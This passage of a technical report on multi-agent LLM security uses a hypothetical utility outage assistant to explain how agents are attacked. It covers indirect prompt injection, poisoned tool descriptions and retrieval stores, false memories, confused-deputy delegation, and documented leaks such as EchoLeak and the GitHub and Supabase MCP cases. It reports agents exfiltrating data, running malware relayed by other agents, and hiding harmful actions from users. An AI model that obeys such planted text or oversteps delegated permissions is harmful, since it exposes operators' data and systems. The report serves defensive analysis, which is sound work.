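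In the outage example, the entry points include the code that imports tickets and supplier bulletins. The channels are the contractors' portal and the suppliers' feed, and the data items are the stored tickets and bulletins. This inventory is useful because an operator can't protect every place where outsiders can put text into the system without first listing them all. But an inventory of the outer boundary is the same whether or not the agents share S, because no outsider writes to S directly.

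Counting agents and tools doesn't show which parts of a system can influence others. For example, two systems could each have five agents and the same tools. In the first, the agent that reads tickets can also draft work orders. In the second, separate agents do these jobs, with no connection between them. Only in the first system can what a contractor writes in a ticket influence a work order.

The danger comes from paths that connect text an outsider can write to a tool that can change something. In ordinary software, programmers decide in advance which inputs can affect which actions. But an agent may repeat anything it has read in what it writes next, so each connection between agents can let every upstream input affect more of the system. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that securing agents one at a time cannot deal with threats that arise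 from their interaction, including interaction through a shared environment. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, single out shared memory and authority passed from agent to agent as security concerns. They used generative AI to draft their list of threats, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often those threats occur.

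### Counting paths in the outage example

D reads text from outsiders, and R can draft a work order, so the operator needs to know how text can get from D to R. An arrow from one part to another means the second can read what the first wrote. A simple path visits no part twice.

Without S, there is only one simple path: D → P → R. D, G and C exchange messages only with P, so everything that reaches R has to pass through the planner. When all five agents can read and write S, there are eight:

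1. D → P → R
2. D → S → P → R
3. D → S → G → P → R
4. D → S → C → P → R
5. D → P → S → R
6. D → P → G → S → R
7. D → P → C → S → R
8. D → S → R

The network database M adds no paths, because G and C can read it but no agent can write to it.

The eighth path is the only one that bypasses both the planner and the checker. Suppose a nearby generator must run while the line is out, but the contractor writes in the ticket that none is needed. D copies that claim into S as background. P and C may reach the right conclusion from the simulation, but R also reads D's note and might leave the generator requirement out of the draft. The path is the same whether the contractor made an honest mistake or planted the claim.

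The first path does not include C, the checker, either, although P normally consults C before writing to R. That consultation goes from P to C and back, and a simple path cannot visit P twice. The count shows where text can go, and P can send its conclusion to R without C's agreement.

More direct links would add paths even faster. If n agents could all message one another, with no shared store, the number of simple paths from one particular agent to another would be

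$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-2} \frac{(n-2)!}{j!}$$

because text can pass through any selection of the other agents in any order. Five agents have 10 pairs and 16 such paths from D to R. Six agents have 15 pairs and 65 paths. Exposure, measured this way, outgrows even Metcalfe's generous estimate of value.

The number of paths to R doesn't measure how likely an error is to reach it, because that also depends on how likely the error is to survive each step. A long path may garble a planted instruction before it reaches R, and a short path with no check may matter more than the other seven combined.

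### Useful combinations and reachable ones

A shared store makes eight paths available, but the operator may want only one or two of the combinations it allows. For example, C might benefit from reading G's assumptions in S, and R might need the crew's contact details from D. The value of S depends on the combinations that improve the work, but exposure depends on all those the permissions allow, including ones nobody had in mind.

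The outage example starts with two outside sources (tickets and bulletins) and one tool for drafting work orders. There are eight routes between D and R, so outside text can reach a work order by 2 × 8 × 1 = 16 paths. The table shows how each of four hypothetical additions would change this number on its own.

| Added connection | Likely benefit | Paths from outside text to R's write tools |
|---|---|---|
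| G reads an internal table of line ratings in hot weather | More accurate studies in summer | 16 |
| A second checker exchanges messages with P and shares S | May catch errors that C misses | 20 |
| D reads suppliers' emails | Occasional early news of a fault | 24 |
| R can also edit the outage calendar | Saves staff from copying dates | 32 |

The ratings table could be the most valuable of the four, and it adds no paths as long as outsiders cannot write to it. The second checker adds two routes between D and R, both through the new agent, and leaves D → S → R as open as before. Reading suppliers' emails adds a third outside source, even if most of the emails are irrelevant to outages.

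Giving R access to the calendar saves a few minutes of copying but doubles the number of paths. The count also doesn't reflect the difference in risk between the two write tools. A person approves each work order before it takes effect, but R's calendar edits will take effect immediately unless the operator adds a similar step.

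## How data that an agent reads can become an instruction

Every path counted in the outage example starts with text from a contractor or supplier. An attacker can use such a path to give orders if any model along it follows the text as an instruction.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types an instruction to the model as its user. In indirect injection, the instruction is inside something the agent reads while working for somebody else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also distinguishes persistent injection, which comes through stored memory, and transitive injection, which comes through a tool's output. Contractors and suppliers never talk to the agents in the outage example, so only these three less direct forms matter there.

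### Documents and tickets

When agent D opens a ticket, the harness copies the text into D's context, after the operator's rules and P's question. D has to interpret the ticket to summarise it, and the boundary fails at this step because the same computation interprets the text and determines what D does next. A ticket might properly state that the line must be earthed at both ends before work starts. If the same field also contains a sentence addressed to the software that reads tickets, only its meaning distinguishes it from the earthing requirement.

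Researchers usually start measuring this with AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built around four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. A program then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's report of its actions.

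The tests covered ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The main attack was a generic message that presented the attacker's task as something to do first. Its best version succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of tests. In the Slack tests, the rate reached 92%, possibly because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried. The attack used fixed wording. Choosing the best of four wordings for each task raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

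Researchers still use AgentDojo, which has grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The 2024 success rates come from models that have long been superseded.

### Tool results

A tool that works correctly can still return hostile text. A grid simulator returns voltages and flows, but it may also return substation names, comments that engineers typed into the network file, and error messages that repeat part of the input. The harness adds all of this to the agent's context. The operator trusts the simulator's calculations, but the model has no reliable way to apply that trust only to the numbers and not to the text that comes with them.

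An injection's position in a tool's response also affects how often it succeeds. In AgentDojo, injections near the end worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70% against GPT-4o.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested this route with agents that work through a command line. They gave the agents 40 long tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a service, and hid instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. Across 19 models, from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates for individual models between 3.2% and 41.9%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. An operator who relies on refusals to detect attacks would therefore miss nearly all of them, including most that fail.

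### Tool descriptions

With MCP, the model receives a supplier's descriptions of its tools and their input fields before any work begins. The supplier, or someone who has taken over its server, can poison a description by hiding instructions in it.

The agent doesn't have to call the poisoned tool for the attack to work. Suppose the operator connects agent G to an outside weather service. G then reads the service's description along with the simulator's in every study, even those unrelated to weather, and that description could influence how G uses the simulator. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites earlier work in which such attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time, although the agent never called the poisoned tool.

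Reviewing a tool's description once is not enough, because a server that passed an audit can later change it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to pin a description to an approved version. *Exposed by Design* (2026) calls this change dynamic tool poisoning and checks for it by requesting a server's tool list twice and comparing the two. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so even an honest supplier's wording affects which tools they use.

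Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models and 12 frameworks, the software packages developers use to build the harness. In 26 of the scenarios, the hostile text was in the tool description. Unlike earlier tests, theirs executed the tool calls, and a separate server recorded whether stolen data arrived. This matters because the outcomes of some MCP evaluations can depend partly on how the researchers labelled a run, a problem that *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines.

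Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. In 64.9% of these successes, the evidence was that the agent called the attacker's tool. In 23.0% the agent contacted the attacker's server, and in 12.1% the researchers confirmed that secret data had arrived. Success therefore usually meant that the agent acted on the attacker's instruction, and less often that it leaked data.

The choice of model affected the results much more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the twelve frameworks had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none contained a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. Because the scenarios were fixed, these figures measure how models handle known techniques, not how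 long they would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

### Poisoned retrieval databases

A retrieval system commonly converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the agent's query. It then ranks the passages by a score such as

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

where q is the query's vector and d the passage's. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. It measures how closely a passage matches the query and contains no information about who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

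An attacker who can add a document to the collection can write it to score highly on particular queries, such as questions about one type of transformer. The document may have no effect for months, until someone asks a matching question and the harness pastes the document into the model's context. The boundary fails when the model relies on the text because the ranking program ranked it as relevant.

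An attacker may need to poison very few documents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, succeeded more than 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of a collection. In a library of 10,000 bulletins and outage reports, that would be fewer than ten documents. AgentPoison's attacker could write to the collection and optimised the text for the system's search method. A contractor whose tickets go straight into a searchable archive can also add text to it, but probably can't optimise that text for the search method.

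### Long-term memory

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe with two equations how text passes from one session to the next:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

At the start of session t, the retrieval step ρ uses the new request $x_t$ to select text $c_t$ from the memory that earlier sessions left. When the session ends, the update step U combines its record, $\tau_t$, with the old memory to produce the new memory, $M_t$. If $\tau_t$ contains hostile text from a tool, the update can write that text into memory.

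When an agent updates its memory, it often rewrites what it saves, which can remove evidence of where the text came from. The agent may turn a sentence in a contractor's ticket into a note that the operator prefers a certain procedure. When a later session retrieves that note, it looks like the operator's wish. The agent may also save a new record of having followed the procedure, so deleting the original note would still leave the procedure in memory.

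Yang and colleagues placed hostile text in a single tool result and observed the sessions that followed, using 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They tested five memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6-Luna, and all five were susceptible. When a second model rewrote the hostile text based on how each memory system worked and how earlier attempts had gone, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%, depending on the system.

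Other experiments measure the steps separately. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tried to plant false memories about the user through documents and web pages. Assistants saved them in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model.

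The whole attack is less likely to work, because the assistant must also retrieve the false memory later. If an assistant saved nearly every false memory but retrieved it in only a quarter of later sessions, the attack would affect roughly 15–22% of those sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found an average success rate of 50.46% across two agents and six classes of attack. Attacks succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote memory more readily, which is also what makes memory useful.

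In the outage example, S works like memory if the operator reuses the case file. A note that D saves during Tuesday's outage request could then affect a different request in March.

### Why filtering is harder than for databases

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a program looks up a contractor by name and builds the database command by pasting in whatever the contractor typed. Certain punctuation can end the name early, so that the database treats the rest of the entry as a new command. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use for such commands.

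The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. The database fixes the command's structure before it fills in the name, so it can only compare the name with other names. This protection works for every possible entry because the database's language has exact rules about what counts as a command.

Debenedetti and colleagues trace prompt injection to language models' lack of a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. A filter therefore has to classify a passage as an attack or not by its wording, and it will sometimes be wrong.

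That judgement is difficult because legitimate documents are also full of instructions. A switching procedure, for example, consists almost entirely of them. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that AgentDyn, a successor to AgentDojo, deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored every instruction in its documents would be safer, but it would fail at much of its work.

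In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often injection detectors raise false alarms. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages that were identical except that one page contained an injection. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score among the general-purpose models they asked to find the injections, but it wrongly flagged 14–15% of the clean pages. At that rate, an operator with 200 harmless tickets a day would have nearly 30 false alarms to review. A small detector they trained on such pairs wrongly flagged 1.35–7.40% of clean pages, depending on the page format. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection when they met it during a task.

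Attackers can also disguise the wording. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection was in a different language from the page. Other techniques use characters invisible on screen or split an instruction across several tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner based on the recommended checks for tool descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

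Filters and warnings are still worth having because they make attacks succeed less often. On a set of especially successful attacks in INFUSE, separate guard models cut the success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Stricter standing instructions cut it to 14.3%, but some models then did worse at their ordinary tasks. Neither defence gives the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does, so some designers instead limit what an agent can do after it has read outside text.

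### Attackers who adapt

Most of the percentages so far come from attacks that the researchers wrote in advance, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure. Chen and colleagues took most of their injections from live websites that a commercial browsing agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. When they replayed injections unchanged, only a few percent succeeded. When a program revised each injection using the target agent's responses, the average success rate across agents rose to 78.79%, and the highest was 95.41%. An operator that tests its system only with a published list of attacks could wrongly conclude that the system is nearly immune.

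People are good at adapting attacks too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent marks an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Someone who approves work orders from R's draft would likewise see no sign of such an attack.

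All 13 models failed at least some of the time. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. These rates look low next to the others, but they count every attempt, including poor ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

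If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If each has an 8.5% chance, 20 attempts give an 83% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is only roughly true.

Participants could see the conversation and the agent's reply, and they knew which action they had to cause. A contractor sending tickets to a utility would normally know none of this, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An insider, or an attacker with a copy of the same commercial product, would have some of these advantages.

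A defence can also seem sound for a long time before it fails. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker sent prompts directly to the model for up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on a model's judgement lasted 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so they would have passed a test that stopped at 200.

### Three documented leaks

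Injection is particularly damaging when an agent can read private data, receive text from outsiders, and send information out. Three demonstrations from 2025 involved this combination.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. The security company Aim Security, which disclosed it in June 2025, showed that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in the email. It put internal data in the web address of an image, and the request for that image sent the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

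In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak through the MCP server for GitHub, a service that stores program code. They put instructions in a bug report on a public repository. When the repository's owner asked an agent to review the open reports, the agent followed the instructions, read the owner's private repositories, and posted details from them in a public proposal for a code change.

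Another security company, General Analysis, did much the same with an MCP connection to Supabase, a database service. This time the instructions were in a customer's support ticket. Acting within its permissions, a developer's agent with full access to the database read the ticket, looked up a table of secret access tokens, and copied them into the support conversation, where the customer could see them.

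Researchers carried out all three attacks, so none shows how often criminals succeed. *BrowseSafe++* provides better evidence that people are attempting them, because 32,187 of its page pairs contain injections found on live websites.

The outage example has the same three ingredients if R's work orders go to contractors. The private data are in M, the outside text is in the tickets, and the work orders can carry data out of the organization. No single agent has access to all three, but D's notes and G's assumptions both go into S, which R reads before it drafts a work order.

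### False facts contain no instruction

An attacker can also cause harm without giving the model any instructions. The two parallel lines, for example, fail the N-1 test because the loss of one would leave the other carrying 120 megawatts, above its rating of 100. If an attacker changed that rating in the database to 125, or someone mistyped it as 125, the simulation would pass and the agents would correctly report that it passed. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch the change, because the only thing wrong is a number, and 125 is an ordinary rating.

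*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites a test of TwinGridShield, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions against a model of the grid. TwinGridShield accepted 30% of unsafe actions when the model's line ratings were 20% too high.

Xia then compared false data with injected text in a simulated distribution grid with 26 solar installations. The agent had to decide whether some of them could export more power without raising the voltage more than 5% above its nominal level. In some cases, an attacker falsified the installations' readings to make an unsafe request look safe. In the median case, the largest change to any reported voltage was 0.53%, and the false readings usually passed the standard statistical tests for bad data. Xia repeated these cases with an added note that no verification was necessary, supposedly from the company managing the installations. A third set of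 cases involved no attack, but the grid records listed an installation on the wrong phase of the three-phase network.

The table shows how many unsafe requests ended in excessive voltage. The script in the top row uses the state estimate and the grid model without checking either.

| Who decided | False readings (29 unsafe requests) | False readings and note (29) | Wrong phase in records (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
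| Script | 29 | 29 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models did far better than the script because they could read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter. With no gate, they chose to read them in 89–100% of runs. The note led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet read twelve meters in the wrong places before its one mistake. The counts are too small to rank the three models. The attacker also didn't adapt the false readings or the note to the models' behavior.

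The meters helped less with the wrong phase because their records contained the same phase labels as the rest of the grid data. An agent could find that the two sources agreed and still be wrong. In the outage example, C is meant to catch a wrong rating in G's study, but it would look up the rating in M, where G found it.

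## Delegated authority and trust between agents

When the checker, C, looks up a line rating in database M, the database checks whether C may read ratings, but it has no information about the maintenance planner whose question to P started the work. Designers of a multi-agent system therefore have to decide what happens to a person's authority as a request passes from agent to agent. They also have to decide which messages an agent may rely on without checking, which is what trust between agents means in practice.

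### Whose permissions apply

Suppose a person asks agent A for something, A delegates part of the job to agent B, and B calls a tool. The call carries a credential, usually a token, a string of characters that the tool accepts as proof of permission. What the tool allows and which name it logs depend on who owns the token.

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than to a person. An operator might create one called "outage-assistant" for all five agents in the outage example. The account needs every permission that any agent might need for any user, so a trainee's question runs with the same permissions as a manager's, and the log shows "outage-assistant" for both.

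Alternatively, A can pass on the person's own token. The tool then applies that person's permissions, but B receives all of them, including those the task doesn't need. If a manager who may edit line ratings asks about an outage, every agent that handles the token can edit them too until the token expires. The log will attribute any such edit to the manager. Many tokens also work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one from another computer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls this threat token replay.

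A third arrangement issues a new, narrower credential at each step. If $E_0$ is the set of actions the person may take, and $G_k$ is the set that the k-th delegation allows, then the permissions left after that delegation are

$$E_k = E_{k-1} \cap G_k$$

This set of permissions can shrink but can't grow. The manager's credential for P might allow reading but not editing, and P's credential for G might allow reading only the ratings near one line. If G follows a planted instruction to edit a rating, the database will reject the edit.

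| Credential | Identity the tool sees | Permissions that apply | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The software | Everything any user's task might need | The account's name |
| Person's token, passed on | The person | Everything that person may do | The person, even when an agent acted |
| Narrowed credential | The agent, acting for the person | Only what the person and every delegation allow | The person and the agents, if each step adds its name |

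OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, defines tokens that name both a person and the agent acting for them. A token can also list the agents earlier in the chain. These names help investigators afterwards, but under the standard, the tool receiving the token does not use them to decide whether to allow the call.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that can be narrowed by task purpose, data sensitivity, permitted operations, where data may go, and how many more times an agent may delegate. Code outside the language model checks every movement of data. Withdrawing a credential also withdraws all those derived from it, so if the manager cancels the request, both P and G lose access.

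The protection fails if one step does not pass on the limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a person authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm which agent called it, but it cannot detect that the call exceeded what the person authorised.

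Delegated authority can also expose restricted information without an attack. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated company workflows with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. In one workflow, an agent relayed a person's question to a specialist agent that had access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached a person who had no right to it. Every model leaked information at least once, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in six of its nine runs. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but it never did. The relaying agent rarely stopped a leak, passing on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

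The researchers then changed the workflow so that each delegated request included the person's permissions. None of 20 new runs leaked information, and the person still got an answer in all of them. The researchers tested this repair on only one model, but it has a good chance of working with others because it relies on permissions rather than the model's discretion. At a grid operator, the equivalent leak would occur if a contractor asked about one line and learned how heavily neighbouring lines were loaded, because G can read all of M.

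### How trust becomes transitive

If A accepts whatever B writes, A is exposed to everyone who can influence B. Let I(A) be the people and organisations whose text A reads directly. The full set of parties that can influence A is then

$$T(A) = I(A) \cup \bigcup_{B} T(B)$$

where the union on the right covers every agent B whose messages A accepts. In the outage example, P accepts D's summaries. If 300 contractors can file tickets and 40 suppliers can publish bulletins, P is exposed to 340 outside parties, as well as to anyone who steals one of their logins. A diagram of P's connections would show only four other agents and the case file.

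Like rewritten memories, summaries can hide this exposure. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out that a confused deputy can arise when an agent forwards a summary of untrusted content to an agent with more privileges.

Many systems also have a hierarchy that increases the effect. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), subordinate agents typically carry out a coordinator's instructions without checking them independently. An attacker who misleads D, which has few privileges, may therefore get P to send instructions to G and R.

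The set T(A) may also extend outside the organisation. If a supplier uses an agent to write its bulletins, D is exposed to whatever that agent reads. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent from those where several organisations follow agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. A utility can refuse a supplier's bulletins but has no control over what the supplier's agent reads.

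### From procurement to work orders

Norm Hardy's 1988 article on the confused deputy described a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected folder so that it could record usage statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of a file in that folder that held the billing records. The user couldn't write to the folder but the compiler could, so it overwrote the records, using permission it had been given for recording statistics.

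The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a modern version, in which an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. The logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own identity.

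The attacker in this scenario doesn't need the agent's password. The tool was low-risk only in that it could do little by itself, but the agent that read its replies could approve payments.

A utility could make the same mistakes with work orders. Suppose the operator in the outage example wants to save staff time, so it lets R edit the outage calendar and email contractors. It also connects R to a small vendor's tool for looking up crews' phone numbers. Over the next few months, P starts to treat every date in the calendar as agreed and plans other outages around it.

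An attacker who controls the phone tool adds a sentence to one of its replies, saying that the crew needs to move Tuesday's job to Thursday. R has permission to edit the calendar, so it moves the job. The parallel line may already be out of service on Thursday. G's study of Tuesday is still correct, but it no longer describes the planned work. The calendar's log shows an ordinary edit by R.

A narrowed credential would stop this attack if R's task was only to find a phone number, because the credential would not permit calendar edits. It would not help if R's task was to reschedule jobs at the crews' request, because R would then be authorized to move the job. In that case, someone would have to confirm with the crew that it had made the request.

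The timing of permission checks also matters. The Directorate warns about systems that check permissions once at start-up and keep using the result. In its example, a customer-support agent continues to rely on stored authorisations after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. If R worked this way, an administrator could withdraw its access to the calendar without stopping the next edit.

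Limiting each agent separately does not limit what the agents do together. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, several agents could each pay compensation to the same customer, up to their own approval limits. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments exceeded the company's cap. At a utility, two agents that are each allowed to approve one outage could together take both parallel lines out of service.

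### Experiments on trust between agents

In a widely repeated finding, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that 82% of the 17 language models they tested carried out a malicious request from another agent, including some that had refused it from a user. They gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them run a command that would install malware and give an attacker remote control. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

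Seven of the 17 models ran the command when it was in the user's message, and nine ran it when it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved. Fourteen ran it when one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent. At least eight of those 14 had refused the command when it was in the user's message. Only Claude 4 Sonnet refused in all three tests.

It is less clear that the models complied because the request came from another agent, since the wording of the task may partly explain the difference. In the first test, the user asked the agent to judge whether the text looked malicious and to run it only if it was safe. In the third test, the second agent got no such prompt to inspect the command, and it had standing instructions to expect other agents to call on it to complete specific operations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B also reversed the general pattern by running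 the command from the document but not from another agent.

The difference looks smaller in an expanded version of the paper, which tested 18 models with six versions of the attack and counted a model as vulnerable if any version worked. By that measure, 17 models were vulnerable to the user's message and all 18 to the other agent. Across the individual attempts in the appendix, the attack succeeded about three-quarters of the time through the user's message and about four-fifths of the time through the other agent. There is strong evidence that agents obey one another, but the 82% figure overstates the evidence that they obey other agents much more readily than users.

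The researchers also tested three models with more limited tools in place of the command line. With a tool meant only to check whether a network address responds, the attack through a second agent failed on all three models, because the second agent took the address from the message and ignored the rest. With a tool built around a file-search program that can also run commands, the attack succeeded on all three. An operator should therefore check every option of the program behind a tool, including those the tool's description leaves out.

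These models are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on models from 2026. The leaks that Ma and colleagues reported show that newer models still fail to check delegated requests, but nobody in that workflow was trying to deceive the models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested deliberate attacks on newer models, though not attacks through another agent. In its legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most planted instructions that were openly harmful, but its resistance dropped sharply when the instructions looked like ordinary steps in the work, as most messages between agents do.

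An attack can also succeed without any agent accepting an openly malicious request. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, did this with fake error messages. In their simplest example, the user asks to see a file, and a coordinator passes the job to an agent that reads files. The file contains a fake error message saying that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a program to get access. The file-reading agent reports this error as the result of its task. To finish the job, the coordinator tells a third agent to run the file, which connects the computer to the attacker.

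The researchers call this a confused-deputy attack because the attacker's request reaches the coordinator as a status report from a trusted agent. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with few changes to the default settings. A malicious web page led these systems to run harmful code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time for some combinations of model and coordinator. Earlier kinds of indirect injection almost never worked on the same systems.

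One agent's refusal did not always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and another agent executed it.

The agents in all three frameworks could run code, which an outage assistant may not need to do. But the same method could work with less powerful tools. For example, a ticket might contain a fake error saying that its attachment will open only after someone creates a preliminary work order. D would report the error, and P might ask R to draft the order.

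### The Salesloft Drift breach

An attacker who steals a credential doesn't need to persuade an agent. Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Many also connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. For each connection, Drift held a token that gave it access to that business's Salesforce account.

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from these accounts. Google's threat intelligence group dated the activity to 8–18 August and said it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products, were among the companies that confirmed they had lost data. The attacker searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys that could open further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's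 tokens on 20 August.

The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce accepted them without asking for a password or a second login step. The attacker did not use prompt injection or exploit a flaw in Salesforce's own platform. A company with excellent protection for its own staff accounts could still lose data because a supplier held a working token.

The breach affected business records, not control systems, but a company that hosts agents for many utilities would hold a similar collection of tokens. If 40 utilities gave it access to their work-order systems, one theft could expose all 40. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. Tokens that expire quickly and work only from the agent's own machine would limit what a thief could do. Narrow permissions would limit the damage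 further, since a thief couldn't use a token that only allows reading next week's outages to create a work order.

### What proof of identity establishes

The Directorate recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, that the operator keep a registry of approved agents, and that systems deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. It also recommends mutual authentication, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity before they exchange data. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adds digital signatures on messages between agents, so that the recipient can detect changes made in transit.

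A signature can also protect an agent's description, the document that tells other agents what it does and how to reach it. Each of these measures answers a limited question:

| Measure | What it establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The operator approved this agent for a role | That the agent still behaves as it did when approved |
| Signed description | Who issued the description, and that nobody has altered it | That the agent can do what the description claims |
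| Mutual authentication | Which agents are at the two ends of a connection | That the messages they exchange are true |

These measures would stop an attacker on the network from posing as C and sending P a false approval, but they would not stop D from repeating a contractor's false claim that no generator needs to run during the outage. D is in the registry, its signature is valid, and its connection to P is secure, so the claim passes every check. An attacker who has misled D therefore doesn't need access to the connection.

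Signed descriptions also do not show whether an agent is suited to a task. Ma and colleagues tested a workflow that assigned contract reviews based on agents' claims about their abilities. In 149 of 240 runs, it bypassed the reviewer with access to the necessary company policy. Signing the claims would have shown who made them but would not have improved the choice of reviewer.

Knowing who sent a message can even reduce scrutiny. In another of their workflows, a reviewer had to identify the cause of an incident after someone wrongly blamed a supplier. The reviewer's public report repeated the false claim in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The reviewer also opened fewer evidence records when the vice-president made the claim. A follow-up suggested that the power mattered more than the title, but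 it had only 48 runs and the difference could be due to chance.

Staff can also be misled about which agent sent a message. Nguyen and colleagues describe dashboards that display whatever name or role an agent puts in its message. A compromised agent could label its output as C's, and its recommendation would appear to have the checker's approval. A dashboard that took the name from the agent's verified key would prevent this forgery, though C's real messages could still be wrong.

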